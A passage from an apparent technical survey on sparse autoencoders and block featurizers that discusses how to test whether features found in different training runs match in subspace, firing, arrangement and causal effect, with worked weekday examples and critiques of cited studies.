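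Time words would make a good first test case. In one SASA dictionary for GPT-2, a single group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the group's subspace. A run with another seed might put days in a separate group. The two groups' subspaces could then overlap only partly, even if both contained the same weekday plane. Comparing the principal components of each group's contributions on weekday names alone would test directly whether they share that plane.

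## Checking that matched subspaces do the same work

The weekday blocks from two runs can span the same plane and still fire on different text, place the days in different orders around the circle, or affect the model's predictions differently. Principal angles can't detect these differences, because the angles depend only on the directions in which the blocks write. Checking for the first two requires running both featurizers on the same inputs, and checking for different effects on predictions also requires running the rest of the network.

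### Direction, firing and effect

Alongside the decoder cosine and the firing agreement $\rho(j,k)$, Suvorikova and colleagues define agreement in effect as a cosine. Let $F$ be the map from the activation to the model's output. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - z_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x),$$

and the score is the cosine between these changes, taken over all inputs:

$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle e_j, e_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}} .$$

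Direction and firing can vary independently. If the later layers act as a single linear map $J$, agreement in effect combines firing with the directions after the map:

$$s(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k) .$$

Even nearly parallel latents that fire together can have opposite effects. For example, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. If $J$ zeroes the first coordinate, only the second coordinates affect the output, and they have opposite signs.

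The formula has two factors because a latent always writes in the same direction. A block's contribution changes direction with the input, so its effect also depends on the codes, and the comparison has to include them.

### Which latents account for the disagreement

An average over a dictionary gives the same weight to a latent that barely contributes to the reconstruction and one that dominates it. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with energy-weighted transport. They weight each latent by its share of the total energy, where latent $j$ has energy $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$. Moving one unit of weight between two latents adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the transport total. This total is a sum over pairs of latents, so they can trace it to particular latents.

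They applied this to SAEs for TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the smallest model, the mean cost for stories about animals was 1.028 on a scale from 0 to 2. Even comparing an SAE with itself gave a cost of about 0.38. Changes in the latents' energy explained 64% of the gap between animal and family stories, and changes in how the latents fire together explained the rest. With ten seeds, the three larger models showed no clear gap.

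A more consistent result was that weak latents accounted for a disproportionate share of the cost in the larger models. The latents carrying the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the cost, while those carrying about half of the energy accounted for 16–29%. Two runs can therefore agree on most of what they reconstruct and still have many unmatched latents.

The correspondence between two latents can also be lopsided. In one pair that responds to words such as "mom" and "dad", 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

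On TinyStories-1M, about 1% of latents had a counterpart by direction (cosine of at least 0.7), while 29–31% had one by firing ($\rho$ of at least 0.7). Part of this difference is due to chance, because each SAE uses 16 of its 64 latents on every token, so unrelated latents often fire together. All these experiments measure firing, and the results on effects come only from theorems.

### Removing a latent and its match

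Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly measured the effects of removing matched latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs per setting from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched them one-to-one by decoder cosine with latents in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li subtracted one latent's contribution throughout the image, ran the later layers, and then did the same for its match.

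If the two removals change the output by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta_B - \delta_A\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta_A\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rs .$$

The sums run over held-out images, $r$ is the size of run B's effect relative to run A's, and $s$ is the agreement in effect defined above. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If run B's effect has the same direction as run A's but half the size, then $s = 1$ and the pair only just passes.

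| Layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pass rate when encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 80% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |

Li designed the test on the larger layer-11 dictionaries for DINOv2 and therefore left them out of the main comparisons. They still show that the range from 12% to 70% reflects both the layer and the dictionary size. The low rate at layer 6 mostly reflects poor matching, since only 512 of its 2,560 pairs had both cosines above 0.7.

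In the three main settings, no latent passed when Li matched it to an SAE with frozen random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is too low to predict these results. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error between the two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine and $r$ now compares the sizes of the contributions. Even at the best possible $r$, this equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$, it can't fall below 0.51, however similarly the latents fire. An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho \ge 0.866$.

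Li fitted a rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. It mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each main setting, while a rule based on the error at the layer mispredicted 23 to 34. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer rule added about a hundredth of the computing time per pair. It can't completely replace the output test, because one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that weren't used to select the pair.

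Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted sum of all the contributions in the other SAE. This rescued at most 11 of the pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below in any main setting, which is evidence against simple splitting but doesn't rule out rotated axes. Suppose two runs describe a circle with perpendicular axes, and run B's axes are at 45 degrees to run A's. The weighted sum of run B's two contributions that best replaces run A's first contribution is half the original point, with an error of 0.5. Yet the two contributions add up to the same point in both runs, which only a test that removes whole blocks would show.

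### Comparing when two blocks fire

For a block, the norm of the code takes the place of a latent's activation value. Fel and colleagues interpret the norm as a sign that the feature is present and the coordinates as a position on that feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this interpretation works only if the block switches on or off as a whole. The norm is a less reliable sign that a feature is present for a cluster of ordinary latents, which switch on separately.

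The numbers in this weekday example are invented. Runs A and B each have a two-dimensional weekday block with orthonormal directions. The cosines of the principal angles are 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a projection overlap of 0.96. Each block fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, always with a norm of 5, and the two fire together on 900. Applied to the norms, the formula for $\rho$ gives 0.9, compared with about 0.1 if the blocks fired independently.

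The 200 tokens on which only one block fires are worth reading. They might be borderline cases, or one block might also respond to something else, such as months.

The sample also needs to include rare contexts. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated data in which 0.5% of documents had a large effect on the comparison. With 64 documents per sample, 145 of 200 samples contained no such document, and all 145 gave confidence intervals that missed the true values.

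### Fitting a rotation and testing it on new days

Two blocks can fire on the same weekdays but arrange them differently. One way to test this is to fit a single Procrustes rotation on about half the data and apply it to the rest. It's best to hold out whole days, because if the split were by sentence, every test sentence would mention a day that the fit had already included.

The table gives the average angle of each day's code. The rotation comes from Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

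| Day | Use | Run A | Run B | Predicted for run B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Fit | 0° | 122° | 120° | 2° |
| Wednesday | Fit | 103° | 14° | 17° | 3° |
| Friday | Fit | 206° | 275° | 274° | 1° |
| Tuesday | Test | 51° | 74° | 69° | 5° |
| Thursday | Test | 154° | 322° | 326° | 4° |
| Saturday | Test | 257° | 230° | 223° | 7° |
| Sunday | Test | 309° | 169° | 171° | 2° |

The best fit is a reflection that sends each angle $\theta$ to $120^\circ - \theta$, so the days run in the opposite direction in run B. All four test days fall within 7 degrees of their predicted positions, while neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart. If the days in run B were at seven evenly spaced points in random order, the chance of matching run A's order up to rotation and reflection would be 1 in 360.

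When both blocks come from the same network, the decoder directions also predict the rotation. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the two blocks' directions. If both blocks add the same vector, then $z_A U^{\top} = z_B V^{\top}$, and therefore

$$z_B = z_A\,U^{\top}V .$$

In this example, the matrix $U^{\top}V$, which is used to compute the principal angles, should be close to the fitted reflection. If it isn't, the two blocks write the same day at different points in the shared plane, and the fitted rotation alone would not show this.

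### Removing each block's contribution

The next step is to subtract each block's contribution from the original activation and compare the changes in output, as Li did for single latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an SAE's reconstruction with and without a latent. This works well within one run, but two runs have different reconstructions, so their changes would be measured from different baselines.

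The changes need to be compared input by input. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that a latent's effects on the output rarely had the same direction across contexts. The effects varied most for latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Two blocks could therefore have similar average effects but different effects on most inputs.

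Suppose that, over a set of weekday prompts, the squared changes sum to 200 for run A and 180 for run B, and the dot products between them sum to 175. Then

$$\epsilon = \frac{200 + 180 - 2 \times 175}{200} = 0.15 ,$$

which passes Li's threshold, and the agreement in effect is 0.92. As a control, one can remove a random two-dimensional contribution of the same size.

Agreement here might only mean that both removals erase the same general information about weekdays. To test whether the model uses position on the circle the same way in both runs, the experimenter has to change that position.

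### Moving along the circle in both runs

The experimenter runs the prompt "Two days from Monday is" and adds the vector that moves run A's code from Monday to Tuesday. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Thursday. The fitted reflection turns run A's 51-degree step forward into a 51-degree step backward in run B.

Suppose the logit for Thursday (its score before conversion to a probability) starts 4.0 below the logit for Wednesday. Run A's step raises it to 1.5 above Wednesday's logit, and the mapped step in run B raises it to 1.1 above. Without the reflection, the step would move run B's code from Monday to Sunday, so the answer should become Tuesday.

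Each step should end at a position that the block produces on real text, because Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that points between the days may not represent anything. Steps of equal length in random directions provide a control.

Within one network, if the planes coincide and the fitted rotation equals $U^{\top}V$, both steps add the same vector, so the outputs must agree. The test therefore measures only the effect of any remaining difference between the blocks. It is more informative for separately trained networks, where the two steps pass through different layers.

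### Equal performance with different features

Two SAEs can also perform equally well without sharing features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, across three language models and four SAE designs. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens often preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAEs, and they were about as good at predicting a concept from one latent.

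The features matched much less well. Under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule with a threshold of 0.7, the shared fraction for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The two matching methods chose the same partner for 66.6% of BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens, but latents paired by both methods can still respond to different things. In one example, the matched latents responded to medical topics in one SAE and to mathematics and code in the other.

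The study compares data budgets but doesn't report how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds match. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. If the runs did share starting weights, the matching methods may sometimes agree because both latents still resemble their common starting point.

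More data might also raise Li's pass rates, because those SAEs trained on patches from only 4,000 images. But Ghosh and colleagues show mathematically that more data guarantees matching features only if training approaches the best possible loss and every solution with that loss has the same features, apart from their order. Block featurizers violate the second condition for individual directions, because rotating a block's axes leaves the loss unchanged.

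### Interpreting mixed results

| Subspaces | Firing and codes | Effects | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Match | Both runs found the same feature, at least on the text tested |
| Match | Blocks fire on different inputs | Differ | The runs divide the feature's inputs differently |
| Match | Blocks fire together, but no rotation fits new data | Differ | The blocks use the same region for different information |
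| Nearly match | Match | Differ | Later layers amplify the remaining difference |
| Differ | Match | Match | The network stores the information twice, or later layers treat the two subspaces alike |
| Differ | Match | Differ | The blocks carry related information that the network uses differently |
| Differ | Differ | Match only on average | Both removals cause similar general damage |

If two blocks in the same subspace fire on different inputs, one run may have split the feature between blocks. The summed contributions of a few blocks could then still match in both firing and effect.

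Duplicate copies are easy to miss if you remove only one block at a time. If later layers can read the weekday from either of two planes, removing one may barely change the output. The denominator of $\epsilon$ is then close to zero, and small differences can make the error very large. Removing both blocks at once would reveal the duplication if it changed the output much more than the two separate removals combined.

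## What a claim to have found a feature can rest on

Suvorikova and colleagues use "latent" for a unit that a featurizer learns and "feature" for the property of the model that it may capture. Claiming to have found a feature means inferring it from a latent, and such claims can be more or less ambitious. Matching weekday blocks might support the claim that two runs found the same plane, but not the claim that they found an axis for "weekend" or that the network uses it.

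| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of rotating the axes |
|---|---|---|
| The runs found a direction | Close matches across independent seeds, with a threshold and chance level | Changes the direction, so a real multi-dimensional feature can fail |
| The runs found a subspace | Small principal angles, a dimension fixed in advance, and a chance level for the same search | None |
| The runs found a shape in the subspace | The same arrangement of codes on new inputs | Turns or reflects the shape but keeps its distances |
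| The runs found a named axis | A reason for choosing the axis that doesn't depend on one run's coordinates | Changes what each coordinate measures |
| The network uses the feature | Interventions that change the output as predicted | None for tests on the whole subspace, but can change the result for a single axis |

### Directions, subspaces and shapes

If rotation doesn't change the loss, a direction that recurs across seeds is informative. The loss does not favor any axis, so something else must have led the runs to the same one, such as a sparsity penalty, the data or a shared starting point.

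Theory can't yet replace repeated training runs. Tajfar and Tajfar prove that a recovered feature will stay recovered if the dictionary changes by less than a certain amount. These guarantees held in all their tests, but dictionaries from different seeds differed too much for the guarantees to be useful for any feature.

Finding a subspace does not show how the activations are arranged inside it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* points out that a helix is a one-dimensional curve that spans three dimensions. The three-dimensional subspaces from two runs could match whether the activations in them form a helix, a sphere or a shapeless cloud.

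Rotation preserves distances, so a claim about a feature's shape can still hold after rotation, but testing it takes enough points. Any three points that don't lie on a line lie on some circle, so three categories can't provide evidence of a circular feature. The seven days of the week can provide such evidence if they lie at equal distances from a center and in calendar order in every run. Even then, Gupta and colleagues' findings support only a claim about seven ordered points, not one about a continuous circle.

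A sparse autoencoder can represent a shape in two ways, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A fixed group of latents can span the subspace that contains the shape, or the latents can serve as landmarks along the shape. In the second case, linking nearby landmarks reveals the shape's general form, such as a ring. Landmarks from two runs can lie at different points and still produce the same ring. However, landmarks on an ellipse would also produce a ring, so this test alone can't show that the shape is a circle.

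### Naming an axis

Suppose a researcher wants to call one axis of the weekday plane "weekend". The coordinates of a single run can't justify the name, because another run could rotate them. An outside variable can. Let $y$ be 1 for Saturday and Sunday and 0 for other days, with mean $\bar y$, and let $zD$ be the vector that the block adds. The direction

$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \bar y)\,zD\big]$$

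points towards the weekend days. It doesn't depend on the axes, because rotating the block leaves $zD$ unchanged. Experimenters can also set the outside variable themselves. Jerpelea and Ananthram, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made synthetic images that varied in color, position, orientation, frequency and shape, and found blocks for each property.

An axis found this way can be unimportant to the network. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the same formula gives an equally clear axis for any other neighboring pair, such as Tuesday and Wednesday. The name "weekend" correctly describes what the axis correlates with, but to show that the network treats weekends as special, the researcher would have to move activations along the axis and find that predictions about weekends change more than they do for equal moves in other directions in the plane.

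Principal components with well-separated variances justify only a statistical label, such as "the direction of greatest variance on this text". Suppose the days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and Monday occurs twice as often as any other day. The variance is 0.55 along the line through Monday and 0.44 at right angles to it. With enough data, every run on this text will have the same first component. On text where Thursday is the most common day, the same network's first component will pass through Thursday instead.

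The axis is repeatable in both cases, but it reflects only which day the text mentions most often. Any other convention, such as rotating every block until its first coordinate peaks on Monday, would also give repeatable results, because it selects the same one of many equally good descriptions each time. This repeatability does not show whether the description corresponds to anything in the network.

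A latent that passes the output test in another run may not keep its name there, even though its effect carries over. Li leaves this question open.

### Testing whether the network uses the feature

Successful edits are weak evidence that a featurizer has found something the network uses, since SAEs with frozen random parts edit behavior about as well as trained ones. Activation patching copies part of an activation from one prompt into another and checks whether the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching a subspace can make it look as if the network uses a feature when it doesn't.

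A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for Monday and −1 for Friday, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate controls the output, but it is 0 on every real prompt. The activations are therefore $(1, 0)$ for Monday and $(-1, 0)$ for Friday. Copying only the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ from the Monday prompt into the Friday prompt gives

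$$(-1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,1)\cdot(2,0)\big](1,1) = (0, 1) .$$

The output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the day. On ordinary text, however, the network does nothing with that information.

Copying the whole plane gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged. A causal test on one axis of a block can therefore produce a false positive that a test on the whole block would avoid. Testing a whole subspace can still mislead, because the illusion can also occur in higher-dimensional subspaces. Copying the entire activation provides a useful comparison. If patching a small part has a much larger effect than patching everything, the smaller patch may have put the network in a state that never occurs on real text.

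### Consistency as a standard, or usefulness

Song and colleagues argue that papers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents change with every seed, researchers have to interpret them again after every run. People who receive a dictionary trained on private data also can't tell which latents reflect the data and which are accidents of training. Researchers who use methods such as steering and unlearning assume that their target is well defined.

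Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be useful for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to rest on measured stability. Some researchers object that understanding circuits, the larger mechanisms built from features, matters more than stabilizing individual features. Song and colleagues reply that circuits are hard to verify if the features in them change from run to run.

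Their standard applies to directions. It counts two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and scale of their latents, so two dictionaries that describe the same plane with rotated axes would fail. They list subspace alignment among the broader definitions that future work should develop. A consistency requirement for block featurizers would need such a definition, or it would penalize them for differences in the choice of axes within a block, which don't affect what the block represents.

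Paulo and Belrose regard the features an SAE finds as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. They see researchers as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can then be divided further. Song and colleagues answer that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. The two positions are compatible, because a dictionary can be incomplete and still contain many reproducible features. The evidence from seeds shows that a training method has many solutions, but it can't show that the network itself has no unique set of features.

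### Whether canonical units exist

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They mainly compared SAEs of different sizes rather than SAEs trained from different seeds.

One way to test an SAE's completeness is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE half its size had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. In all, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

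Researchers tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The second SAE approximated each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 latents, called "meta-latents". For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and other topics. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it misses much of what distinguishes the latents.

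Leask and colleagues suggest why SAEs learn such combinations. Six latents could represent three colors and three shapes, with two active for each object. A larger SAE can instead learn one latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and activate only one per object. This makes the code sparser without adding information.

This objection still applies when seeds agree. Paulo and Belrose cite the same study among earlier work that found over 90% of latents shared between seeds in smaller GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty. Those shared latents could still be combinations of simpler ones.

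Peng and colleagues offer the main reply. In their theory, small dictionaries recover the most common features and larger ones add rarer features, so latents missing from a small SAE are not evidence against a canonical set. They also predict that a broad feature that disappears as an SAE grows can return at even larger sizes. They tested this on word prefixes, geography and species, and recovery at every level of each hierarchy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases, recovery of the broad feature fell and then rose again. This weakens the argument that larger SAEs only split features more finely, though the tests used text-embedding models, not the models that Leask and colleagues studied.

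Neither side has settled whether canonical units exist. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure, and their study covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. Peng and colleagues prove that a suitable set of features would be unique if it existed, but they note that a skeptic could doubt their assumptions because the conclusion is so strong.

### When runs agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a latent is real when mistaken latents also tend to recur. Suppose half of the latents correspond to real features, and a real feature recurs in a second run 90% of the time. A latent that recurs then has a 95% chance of being real if mistaken latents recur 5% of the time, but only a 53% chance if a shared bias makes them recur 80% of the time.

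Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found a bias of this kind. They built a toy model with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and four latents each picked up part of the fifth feature, which tended to occur with the features they represented. In a larger toy model, also with too few latents allowed, the correct features had a squared error of 4.88, while the mixed features the SAE learned had an error of 2.73.

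When the number of active latents is too low, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local minimum of the loss. Training more seeds can't fix this, because mixing features lowers the loss whatever the seed. Varying the number of active latents is a better test. In a toy model, the average absolute cosine between latents in the same dictionary was lowest at the correct number.

In synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, the wrong sparsity reduced agreement between runs, which partly supports using agreement to choose settings. But their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M agreed most at the smallest number of active latents they tried, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. Choosing settings for agreement alone could therefore favor dictionaries that mix features.

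The encoder can introduce another shared bias. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that an encoder's design determines what kinds of regions of activation space can switch a latent on, and so builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. Runs that differ only in seed share that assumption, so finding the same feature with a different kind of featurizer is stronger evidence than finding it with another seed.

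Shared starting weights can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which probably helped an earlier study match latents between layers. If two latents start in the same direction and drift independently until each has a cosine of 0.85 with that starting direction, their cosine with each other will be about $0.85^2 = 0.72$, enough to pass the usual threshold.

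### When real features fail to recur

A latent's absence from a second run is weak evidence against its being a real feature if such features are rare. Suppose real but rare features recur in 10% of other runs and mistaken latents in 5%. If the two are equally common in the first run, a latent that is missing from a second run has a 49% chance of being real. A rule that accepts only latents found in every run would reject nearly all the rare features.

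In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers tested four SAE designs on activations generated from 3,200 known features with widely varying frequencies. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Several runs could therefore agree on the common features and all miss the rare ones.

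A latent that appears in only one run can still support a limited claim. The Supreme Court citation latent that Paulo and Belrose found was easy to interpret, although it had no match in the other run. A researcher can test such a latent on new text and measure the effect of removing it. Those tests can show that the latent tracks something real, but not that it would appear in another run.

Gerasimov and colleagues explain many unstable latents as different axes for a shared subspace. This could account for a real feature that fails a test based on directions. It also makes a failed match easier to excuse, because a researcher who can keep enlarging the subspace will eventually find a match. The claim of a shared subspace becomes testable once the researcher fixes the dimension, the number of candidates and the overlap below which a match fails.

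### Two hypothetical reports

Suppose a team trains a block featurizer on GPT-2 small with five independent seeds and reports finding the same weekday plane in every run. The team matched the 4,096 blocks across runs by when they fire, and used a rule fixed in advance to keep two dimensions of each weekday block. Across the ten pairs of runs, the worst match had cosines of 0.98 and 0.94, an overlap of 0.92. The best of 4,096 random planes would overlap by about 0.015. In every pair, a rotation fitted on three days placed the other four days within 8 degrees. A cluster of latents in an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty also spanned nearly the same plane. The team doesn't name the axes or claim that GPT-2 uses the plane to calculate dates.

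This report is sound. The cosines and chance level support the subspace claim, and the test on new days supports the claim that the days have the same arrangement. The ordinary SAE makes it less likely that the result comes only from the block design. The team doesn't claim that the points between days have a meaning or that the same plane exists in another model, and its evidence wouldn't support either conclusion.

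Another team trains two SAEs on GPT-2 small and reports a "time feature". Few latents match between the two SAEs, so the team compares the span of all time-related latents in one SAE with the span in the other and finds an overlap of 0.62. It names one axis "early in the week" because a language model's description of that axis scores well in one run. Patching along the axis changes the predicted day, and the team concludes that GPT-2 uses the axis.

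This report doesn't support its conclusion. The overlap of 0.62 can't be interpreted without the dimension, because it would be substantial agreement between three-dimensional subspaces but barely above chance between 450-dimensional ones. The name comes from one run, and even an SAE with random parts can get good descriptions. The patching result could be the kind of illusion shown in the two-coordinate example. To fix this, the team would need to state the dimensions and all the principal angles, define the axis by an outside variable in both runs, and compare the patch with one that replaces the entire activation.
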